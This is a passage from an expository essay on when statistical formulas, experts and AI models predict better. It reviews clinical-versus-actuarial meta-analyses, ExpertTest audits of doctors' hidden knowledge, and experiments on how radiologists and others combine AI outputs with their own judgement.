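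Grove and colleagues converted each study's result to a common scale and counted one method as better only if it led by at least 0.1. A lead of 0.1 is equivalent to being right 60% of the time instead of 50%, or to a correlation with the outcome of 0.57 instead of 0.50. In their earlier summary of the analysis, Grove and Meehl report that formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate.

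The 64 to 8 split depends on how the analyst counts. Across Grove and colleagues' versions of the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, so this split is at the end of both ranges most favourable to formulas. Grove and Meehl would also give ties to the formula because it costs less. That makes sense for someone choosing one method, but it doesn't help at a safety gate where the expert will stay anyway.

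The clinicians' training and experience made little difference. Unexpectedly, clinicians did worse relative to the models when the data included a clinical interview. Perhaps a vivid impression of the person led them to give too little weight to better evidence. But the studies with interviews may also have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that interviews do harm. The eight studies in which clinicians did better than the models had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl did not find the field they had hoped for, one in which experts do better.

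A later meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) focused on mental-health practitioners. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of 48 predictions, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in 38%. The two reviews draw on overlapping decades of research, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Results are more mixed for medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of conditions such as blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. It compares how many patients the rules and clinicians each cleared, and what share of those patients had the condition after all. In 46 comparisons, no rule did better on both measures. The rules missed a smaller share in 2 comparisons, a similar share in 36 and a larger share in 8. In 9 of the 36,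 the rule also cleared more patients, which is a clear improvement. "Similar" means a statistical test found no difference, and a small study with few missed diagnoses could easily fail to detect one.

The underlying studies were also weak. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many, the researchers who applied the rule may already have known the diagnosis, which would favour the rule. In some throat and ankle studies, the doctors probably knew that every patient would be tested anyway, which may have made them more willing to rule out disease.

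Sanders and colleagues think that the differences between doctors and rules mostly reflect how cautious each was, which a count of correct answers doesn't show. A method that makes more errors in total can still lead to better decisions if it misses fewer cases, as in Assel and colleagues' example of two hypothetical tests.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

A formula can beat an expert even if it was built without outcome data. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, analysed 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists saw only 11 scores per patient from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg regressed the ratings on the 11 scores to produce a formula for predicting that psychologist's ratings. He then used the formula's output in place of the ratings.

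The psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 on average with the actual diagnoses, and the formulas' output correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were modelled on. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

The formulas have an advantage because people are inconsistent. Suppose an inspector rates the danger of four pipes from their corrosion and vibration. Her ratings usually amount to twice the corrosion score plus the vibration score, but on this day she is tired and distracted.

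| Pipe | Corrosion | Vibration | Usual practice | Rating on the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 9 | 11 |

The inspector rates pipe A as more dangerous than pipe B, although B is equally corroded and vibrates more. A regression of her four ratings on the two readings gives exactly 2 × corrosion + vibration, because her inconsistencies cancel out. (They cancel exactly only because of the numbers chosen here, and a real regression would need many more pipes.) The formula contains no information that the inspector lacked, but it ranks the pipes as she would if she were consistent.

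The regression also removes any knowledge that does not fit a weighted sum. If the inspector gave pipe D an 11 because corrosion and vibration together are much worse than either alone, the formula would discard that insight along with the noise.

Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects. A judge's correlation with the outcome is

G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome and the weighted sum of the inputs that best predicts it. Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum of the inputs that best predicts them. G is the correlation between those two sums, and C is the correlation between the first sum's errors in predicting the outcome and the second sum's errors in predicting the ratings. The second sum is the model of the judge, and its correlation with the outcome is G × Rₑ.

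For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The model's correlation is therefore 0.31, while the psychologist's is about 0.29, the sum of 0.24 and about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the model raises the correlation by about 0.07 because the model applies the weights consistently, and lowers it by about 0.05 because the model discards sound judgement that a weighted sum can't capture.

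Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical model, because averaging also cancels the noise in individual ratings. A model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. A large board that already averages its members' ratings may therefore gain little from modelling them.

Consistency is only part of the explanation. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test in which Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced the judges' weights with random ones. They put the inputs on a common scale and fixed the direction of each, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each of five tasks. The table gives the average correlation with the outcome.

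| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

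Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better on every task. The experts' useful contribution was knowing which variables matter and in which direction. According to Dawes, regression weights beat equal weights only when there are about 15 to 20 cases per variable. Equal weights are hard to beat for much the same reason that a plain average of forecasts is. A safety team could build an equal-weight formula even if it had no recorded failures, but would need outcomes to test the formula.

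Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right 74% of the time on average, while statistical models of the officers' judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the models then beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

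### Useful observations, poor verdicts

Dawes concludes that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. His clearest example is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. A regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

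Grove and Meehl describe a similar result from 1941 for schizophrenic patients who received electroshock therapy. The psychologist Wittman combined 30 ratings of each patient, some of them highly speculative, such as whether the patient had a Freudian "anal" or "oral" character. She chose the weights by judgement, based on earlier research. Her scale predicted the correct outcome, out of five, for about 81% of the 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff also assessed the outcomes, and Grove and Meehl suspect this raised the staff's score.

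*In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) reports two experiments. In one, models that used only clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical regression models. In the other, judges' overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of smaller judgements. Dana and Thomas conclude that clinicians supply information missing from a table of past frequencies, but that a fixed rule should combine it. A review board could have specialists rate separate items and agree in advance on how to add up the ratings.

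### Recht's conditions and the broken leg

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition when researchers set up the comparison Meehl's way. That setup requires only a few possible outcomes, machine-readable data available to both sides, and a score averaged over many cases.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them come to harm. For anyone who has only those records, the forecast with the lowest Brier score is 20% for every patient, which scores 0.16. A clinician with no further information who forecasts 10% for half of them and 30% for the other half can expect to score 0.17. The same reasoning applies to every group of identical records, so the best possible forecast is always a statistic of the group. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of metric determines the best method.

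This argument explains less than it seems to. The best forecast uses the harm rates in the cases being scored, which nobody knows beforehand. A formula fitted to few or outdated cases can estimate those rates less accurately than an expert, and Recht himself warns that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades after they have stopped working well. The argument also assumes that experts and formulas have the same data. In most of Grove and colleagues' studies, the clinicians had more data, and the mathematics does not explain why they still did not outperform the formulas.

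Recht also objects to using the average, since the people affected by a decision care more about their own case. Grove and Meehl answer this objection with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. Although there is no long run to average over, the prisoner should still choose the revolver with one bullet.

Meehl gave the best-known example in the expert's favour. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put his chance of going close to zero. Recht's proof does not cover this case, because the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula does not include. Meehl accepted that experts can notice such facts, but he insisted that someone should count how often they are right when they claim to have noticed one.

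An expert who overrides the formula improves the average Brier score only if she is right more than half the time. If she changes the forecast from 90% to zero and the leg is broken, the score improves from 0.81 to 0. If she is mistaken and this is an ordinary Friday, the expected score worsens by the same amount, from 0.09 to 0.90. The threshold is the same whatever the formula's original forecast was.

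At a safety gate, the limit can be far lower. Suppose that harm is 99 times as bad as a safe outcome is good, that the usual risk is 0.1%, and that an engineer reports a crack that would make failure certain. Stopping is better if the crack has more than about a 0.9% chance of being real. An engineer who is right about one in a hundred such alarms is therefore still worth listening to, even though her overrides would badly damage her Brier score.

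Such an engineer's successes are hard to count. An inspection may show whether the crack was real, but if she stopped the operation because of a more general worry, nobody will learn what would have happened if it had continued. The formula's designers can add an input for cracks once someone has reported one, but they can't list every rare and decisive fact in advance.

### What the losing side may still know

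The same gap in the record affects these comparisons. The Oregon students in Dawes's table had all been admitted, so the admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 does not reflect any success it had in turning away weak applicants. The correlation was also calculated from only 23 students, because the committee's rating scale had changed.

A head-to-head comparison of an expert and a model does not show whether combining their forecasts would help, because it leaves out the correlation between their errors. In the crane example, the expert trailed the model by the same margin in every case, but the best weight for her forecast fell from almost a third when their errors were uncorrelated to zero when the correlation was two thirds. Grove and Meehl reject the suggestion that experts and formulas complement each other. They argue that if an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at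 dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. The school does have to make one decision, but it could combine the two forecasts first.

These reviews contain little direct evidence on how experts perform when they use statistical models. Sanders and colleagues found no study that compared doctors who had a rule's result with doctors working alone, so their review cannot show whether the rules add to doctors' judgement.

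Adding the ratings of a typical psychologist in Goldberg's study to the best weighted sum of the 11 scores would raise the correlation with the diagnosis from 0.460 to about 0.465, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. But these psychologists saw only the 11 scores. A doctor who has examined the patient may add much more. To find out, a researcher has to check whether the doctor's judgement still predicts the outcome among patients with the same score.

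## Tests of whether experts know something the model does not

Researchers can use past cases to test whether experts know something the model does not, if the records contain the model's inputs, the expert's decision and the outcome. For example, if doctors' decisions predict which of two patients with identical inputs comes to harm, the doctors probably used information that the inputs leave out.

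An expert can know something a model does not even when her forecasts are much less accurate. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simulation in which the outcome is the sum of two causes and some random noise. The model is the best possible formula for predicting the outcome from the first cause alone. The expert observes both causes, but registers only whether each is above or below zero, and adds noise of her own. The model's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67, or 1.92 after the best linear rescaling of her forecasts. Because only the expert's forecasts contain information about the second cause, the best weighted sum of the two forecasts has an error of about 1.22, lower than either forecast's alone.

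### Swapping decisions between matched cases

ExpertTest, developed by Alur and colleagues, tests the null hypothesis that the expert's decision and the outcome are statistically independent among cases with the same inputs. If this is true, knowing that a doctor admitted a patient doesn't help predict the patient's risk once the inputs are known.

The analyst pairs cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, and counts the expert's errors in those cases. Then the analyst tosses a coin for each pair and, on heads, swaps the expert's two decisions while leaving the outcomes in place. One pass through the pairs gives one artificial record, and a computer can repeat the process a thousand times. Under the null hypothesis that the expert has no extra knowledge, and if the inputs match exactly, the expert was just as likely to make the two decisions the other way round, so the real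 record should look like any of the artificial ones. The p-value is the share of artificial records with fewer errors than the real one, with ties broken at random. A small p-value means that an expert without extra knowledge would rarely have done so well by luck.

Here are six invented pairs of patients with identical inputs.

| Pair | Outcomes | Doctor's decisions | Errors | Errors after a swap |
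|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harm, no harm | admit, discharge | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | harm, no harm | admit, discharge | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | harm, no harm | admit, discharge | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | harm, no harm | discharge, admit | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | harm, no harm | admit, admit | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | no harm, no harm | admit, discharge | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made four errors. Swapping the two decisions in a pair changes the number of errors only if both the decisions and the outcomes differ, so only pairs 1 to 4 are informative. The decisions in those four pairs can be arranged in 16 equally likely ways. One arrangement gives fewer than four errors and four give exactly four, so counting half of the ties makes the p-value 3/16, or about 0.19. This is weak evidence, even though the doctor was right in three of the four informative pairs. If she had also been right in pair 4, the p-value would have been about 0.03.

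Every swap that changes the count either adds one missed case and one needless admission or removes one of each. The result therefore doesn't depend on how much worse a missed case is than a needless admission, which is useful in safety decisions because people often disagree about that.

Poor matches can produce false positives. If one patient in a pair has a slightly faster pulse, the doctor may have admitted the patient for that reason, and the model also uses pulse. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases in which the expert had no private knowledge. When they used all the cases, and so had to pair some that were quite different, the test wrongly found expertise every time. Small mismatches also add up. If they shift the chance of each pair's arrangement from 50% to 50.1%, the upper bound on the false-positive rate rises by almost 10 percentage points over 100 pairs.

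The test also needs many pairs in which the two cases had different outcomes. In another simulation, every pair was of this kind, and the expert could tell which case was which 60% of the time. With 150 pairs, the test detected this about 80% of the time. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same detection rate. If harm follows in one case out of 100 whatever the inputs, only about one pair in 50 has different outcomes, and collecting 150 such pairs takes about 15,000 cases. The analyst would also need to know what would have happened in the cases that the expert stopped, and the lack of this information is a central problem in studies of courts.

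### Bleeding patients at three hospitals

Alur and colleagues applied ExpertTest to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They matched patients on the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score: the eight findings that add points, and sex, which affects how many points a given haemoglobin level adds.

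They counted a patient as harmed if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition. They treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of harm, and compared these decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Harmed patients admitted | Unharmed patients sent home |
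|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule would rank highest on the number of correct decisions, but it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who come to harm. The rule that admits patients with scores above 1, in line with the guidelines, is also correct more often than the doctors, but it misses about 2% of the patients who come to harm, compared with 1% for the doctors.

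The doctors nevertheless passed the test easily. Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two came to harm. The patient who came to harm was the one admitted in 42 pairs and the one sent home in two (p < 0.001). With all 1,808 possible pairs, including 265 that did not match exactly, the split was 66 to 4. With only 100 pairs, it was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so a smaller study could easily have missed the effect.

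The counts also give a rough estimate of how much this knowledge helped. If the doctors had made the same two decisions within each of the 1,808 pairs but chosen at random which patient got which, they would have missed about 31 more patients who came to harm and needlessly admitted about 31 more who did not. The share of wrong decisions would have risen by less than 2 percentage points, but the number of missed cases would have about tripled, because the doctors missed only about 15 of the roughly 1,500 patients who came to harm.

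This estimate assumes that admission did not affect whether a patient counted as harmed, but it may have. A moderate bleed could lead to a procedure in an admitted patient but stop by itself in a patient at home, and only the first patient would count as harmed. Admission would then predict recorded harm even if doctors chose whom to admit at random. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that their data included readmissions. These points reduce the problem but do not remove it. The data covered only readmissions to the same hospital system, so some patients who went elsewhere may have counted as correct discharges.

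These tests are harder to interpret when the expert's job is to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to college advisers who decide which students to help. A positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers used their own knowledge to target the help.

ExpertTest also cannot identify what the doctors knew. They may have known, for example, whether the patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not among the score's nine inputs. No formula that uses only those inputs could replace that knowledge. If blood thinner use were added as a tenth input, the doctors' advantage could shrink or disappear.

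A positive result is a reason to keep the expert, but it doesn't show whether the expert needs the model. To test that, an analyst has to check whether the score still predicts harm among patients about whom the doctors made the same decision. The table suggests that it does: by a rough calculation, about three quarters or more of the admitted patients with scores above 7 came to harm, compared with a quarter or less of the other admitted patients. But doctors who admit two patients may know that one is sicker, and yes-or-no decisions don't record this. A fair test of what a model adds would need the doctors' estimates of each patient's probability of harm.

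### Groups that no feasible model can separate

Exact matching becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A random sample of 2,893 of these patients contained 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, and most combinations had only a few patients. With X-ray images, no two cases would match.

In their 2024 follow-up, Alur and colleagues therefore group patients whom no feasible model can tell apart, even if their inputs differ. The analyst first chooses a class of models that the hospital could realistically use. A group is indistinguishable if the output of every model in the class has almost no covariance with the outcome within that group. Knowing a patient's group may help a lot in predicting their risk, but the models add nothing useful within the group.

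The analyst then predicts the outcome within each group from the expert's judgement alone, using an ordinary regression. If α is the largest covariance that the grouping allows and c is the covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome, then within each group

(error of the regression) + 4c² ≤ (error of any model in the class) + 2α.

Suppose α is zero and half of the patients in a group come to harm. The expert predicts harm for half of the group and is right 60% of the time, so the covariance c is 0.05 and 4c² is 0.01. No model in the class can have a mean squared error below 0.25 in this group, but the regression on the expert's judgement has an error of 0.24.

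This claim is weaker than a positive ExpertTest result because it concerns only the chosen class of models. The expert may have information that the inputs lack, or may combine the inputs in a way that no model in the class can. A hospital that can run only simple models has reason to value either contribution.

For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose decision trees that ask at most three yes-or-no questions in a row about the inputs or the score. This produced seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still appeared to predict harm within them. Adding those decisions to the groups' average risks lowered the mean squared error on 724 new patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, or about 6%. Alur and colleagues do not consider this improvement significant, because the confidence intervals of the two errors overlap widely. But both errors were measured on the same patients, so a confidence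 interval for their difference would have been a more sensitive test.

For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible rules. One rule automatically admits the group with a predicted risk of at least 90% and leaves everyone else to the doctors. The doctors had already admitted everyone in that group, so the rule changed no decisions. Like the doctors, it admits 99.7% of harmed patients and 77.0% of unharmed ones. It could still protect a future patient from a doctor's lapse.

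Another rule uses the doctor's judgement in only one group and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 97.4% of harmed patients and 53.6% of unharmed ones. At a harm rate of 42%, it produces about 10 more missed cases and 136 fewer needless admissions per 1,000 patients. The rule is better only if a missed case is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission. It also falls short of the guidelines' 99% sensitivity target.

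These figures are imprecise because, among 724 patients, the first rule missed only about one harmed patient and the second about eight. Alur and colleagues also compared all 2,187 rules on the same patients, so a rule may look good partly by chance.

### Adding a language model to an existing forecast

Tiwari and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which someone already has a forecast and considers adding a model. They collected 4,974 yes-or-no questions with known answers from nine sources, including prediction markets, forecasting crowds and economic data series. Each question already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a set of statistical models. Four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, produced their own probabilities from the question, its date and the rules for settling it. They were not given the existing forecast and could not search for information.

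After recalibration, the existing forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0757. The best language model scored 0.0946, which is 24.94% worse. Combining the existing forecasts with all four models still lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The weights used to combine them were based only on questions settled before each forecast date.

The gain is small. By the formula for expected Brier scores, correctly moving every forecast by five percentage points would produce about the same improvement. On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money, the score improved from 0.0731 to 0.0694. On Polymarket, where they bet with real money, it improved only from 0.0601 to 0.0597, which could be due to chance.

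The language models contributed less on questions where more people had already taken part. Tiwari and colleagues split the market and crowd questions into four equal groups by participation. The models' combined weight was 0.20 in the group with the least participation and 0.03 in the group with the most. Busy markets may already reflect most of what a language model can offer, but the four groups may also have differed in other ways.

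Tiwari and colleagues then showed the language models the existing forecast before asking for a probability. The models' Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but their combination value fell by 53%, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The correlation between their forecasts and the existing ones rose from 0.60 to 0.84. A team that wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore ask for it before showing the model the existing forecast.

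All these forecasts were retrospective. Tiwari and colleagues used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's training cutoff, but they could not rule out that some answers had leaked into the training data. They also set aside 1,173 later questions as a check. The improvement on those questions was similar, at 0.0023, but its confidence interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, which includes zero, so the check does not confirm the result. None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, so the gain may be much larger or smaller for newer systems.

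### From a signal to a different decision

An expert can pass this kind of test without improving any decision. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms detected a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But among the 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms reported a collapse, the radiologists could still tell some of the healthy patients from the sick ones.

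The published rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The algorithms therefore made 42 errors in this group. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 healthy patients but also cleared 17 of the 106 sick ones, making 41 errors in total. The other two radiologists made 51 and 41 errors. Between 47% and 59% of the patients each radiologist cleared had a collapsed lung. A radiologist's "no" was therefore informative, since it lowered the risk from 72% to roughly 50%, but the remaining risk was still far above a limit of 1% or 5% for sending a patient home.

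The radiologists saw only the X-ray, and would probably have done better if they had examined the patients. But the study counted the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, which favours the radiologists over the model if radiologists tend to make the same mistakes.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that two sources that are each too weak to change a decision may change it together. Suppose a patient's risk of harm is 4% and the limit for discharge is 1%. An examination and a model give independent, reassuring results, each of which divides the odds of harm by three. Either one alone leaves the risk at about 1.4%, so the patient stays in hospital. Together they lower it to about 0.5%, so the patient can go home. An evaluation that tested each source separately would find both useless for this decision.

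People who are shown a model's output may make little use of it, even when combining it with their own information could change a decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much of the available information decisions contain, on a scale where 100% means perfect use of everything on record. In one experiment, people's unaided decisions contained about 15% and an AI system's predictions about 65%. When people saw those predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%.

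## Experiments in which experts are shown a model's output

To measure how well people use a model's output, an experiment must score people alone, the model alone, and people who see the model's output before deciding, all on the same task.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Because the experiments measured success in different ways, they converted the 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

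On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). The table breaks down this second comparison.

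| Experiments | Results | g against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than people | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Creating content | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Making decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Published in 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | −0.90 to −0.21 |
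| Published in 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | −0.76 to −0.18 |
| Published in 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | −0.39 to 0.42 |
| Published in 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.44 |

The result reverses when people are more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of several tasks. People spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. When classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI, which is better than either alone. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People with the AI fell about 19 points short of that ceiling on the reviews and 5 points short on the birds.

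Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as an explanation that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Habit may also contribute. If people habitually give their own view about the same weight in every task, their results suffer little when that view is better than the AI's but a lot when it is worse.

These experiments differ from most safety gates. Crowdworkers supplied 164 of the 370 results, though the type of participant made no significant difference. The scores are also averages over all cases. A reviewer of an early version objects, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions because of rare errors, which barely affect an average. The published article accepts that people may be worth including for this reason, but average accuracy scores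 don't measure whether people do catch rare, serious errors.

The average loss had disappeared in the experiments published in 2022 and 2023. A much larger follow-up on generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again. The follow-up covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20.

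Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the follow-up measured the AI alone, so most of them cannot show whether there was synergy. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the follow-up. People checked 30 papers at each stage, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe as a sanity check. The follow-up's result agrees with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand, so a large error is less likely.

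### How radiologists weighed an algorithm's probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to identify what people do wrong, which an average loss doesn't reveal. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

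In each case, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an algorithm's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Many of the conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists.

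The algorithm had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A regression that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' own had an AUC of 0.88, so using both could improve predictions. When the radiologists saw the algorithm's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the algorithm's shrank by 18%, but their estimates came no closer on average to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average distance from that verdict by 4%.

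The average effect was zero because the algorithm's output improved some of the radiologists' estimates and worsened others. Estimates improved when the algorithm put the chance of a finding close to zero, and got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. The output also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the estimates of those who had been confident that nothing was there.

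Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources. They worked with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The radiologists' final estimates roughly followed the formula

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(algorithm's evidence).

The algorithm's evidence is the factor by which its output should multiply the odds. A radiologist who combined this evidence perfectly with their own assessment would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence about a quarter of that weight.

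The harm comes from the radiologists' second mistake, which was to update as if the algorithm's evidence were independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Giving the algorithm too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a person who adjusts too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

In an invented example, 10% of patients have a certain finding, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 25%, and the algorithm gives 30%. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9. If the algorithm's estimate rested on separate evidence, the correct combined estimate would be 56%. If it rests only on the same shadow the radiologist saw, it adds nothing, and the correct estimate is still 25%. With the weights above, the radiologist ends up at 35%, higher than either original estimate, because the radiologist has counted the shadow twice.

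An algorithm's output should sometimes move a radiologist's estimate in the opposite direction from the one it suggests when taken alone. If the algorithm usually gives 50% for patients whom the radiologist puts at 25%, an output of 30% is reassuring and should lower the radiologist's estimate, even though it is higher than 25%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that 22.5% of cases were of this kind, and seeing the output made the radiologists worse in them. In another 25.1%, the output suggested the right direction and should have been given at least as much weight as it would have had alone, and the radiologists improved a good deal. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but the output should have been given less weight than that, and the radiologists got slightly worse, so the gains and losses almost cancelled overall.

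Agarwal and colleagues inferred this mistake from the radiologists' estimates, without asking them about it. They compared three models of how people might update. The one in which people ignore the overlap fitted best, and only that one reproduced the harm from middling probabilities. The experiment doesn't show why the radiologists ignored the overlap. They knew that the algorithm used only the X-ray, and they had seen its output for 50 example patients. But to correct for the overlap, a radiologist has to know what the algorithm usually gives for patients whose probability she herself puts at 25%. Few people could learn that from 50 examples, though a computer can calculate it from a record of both sets of estimates.

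Combining the sources correctly would have reduced the radiologists' average distance from the specialists' verdict from about 0.22 to about 0.14, according to a rough calculation from the published group averages. The radiologists achieved almost none of that reduction.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which participants also gave an AI's advice too little weight, even though the AI was often more accurate than they were. But people can also follow a model too readily. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, each shown with a category suggested by an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion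 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These findings are compatible, because a radiologist can give an algorithm too little weight on average and still follow it in the cases where it is wrong. The format may matter too, since a single suggested category is easier to adopt than a probability and doesn't show how uncertain the algorithm's output is. In both experiments, the radiologists had trouble telling which outputs to trust.

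Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should send most cases either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. When missing a finding is harmful enough, the best policy for one common finding, a clouded area in the lung, is to send radiologists about half of the cases, most of them without the algorithm's output.

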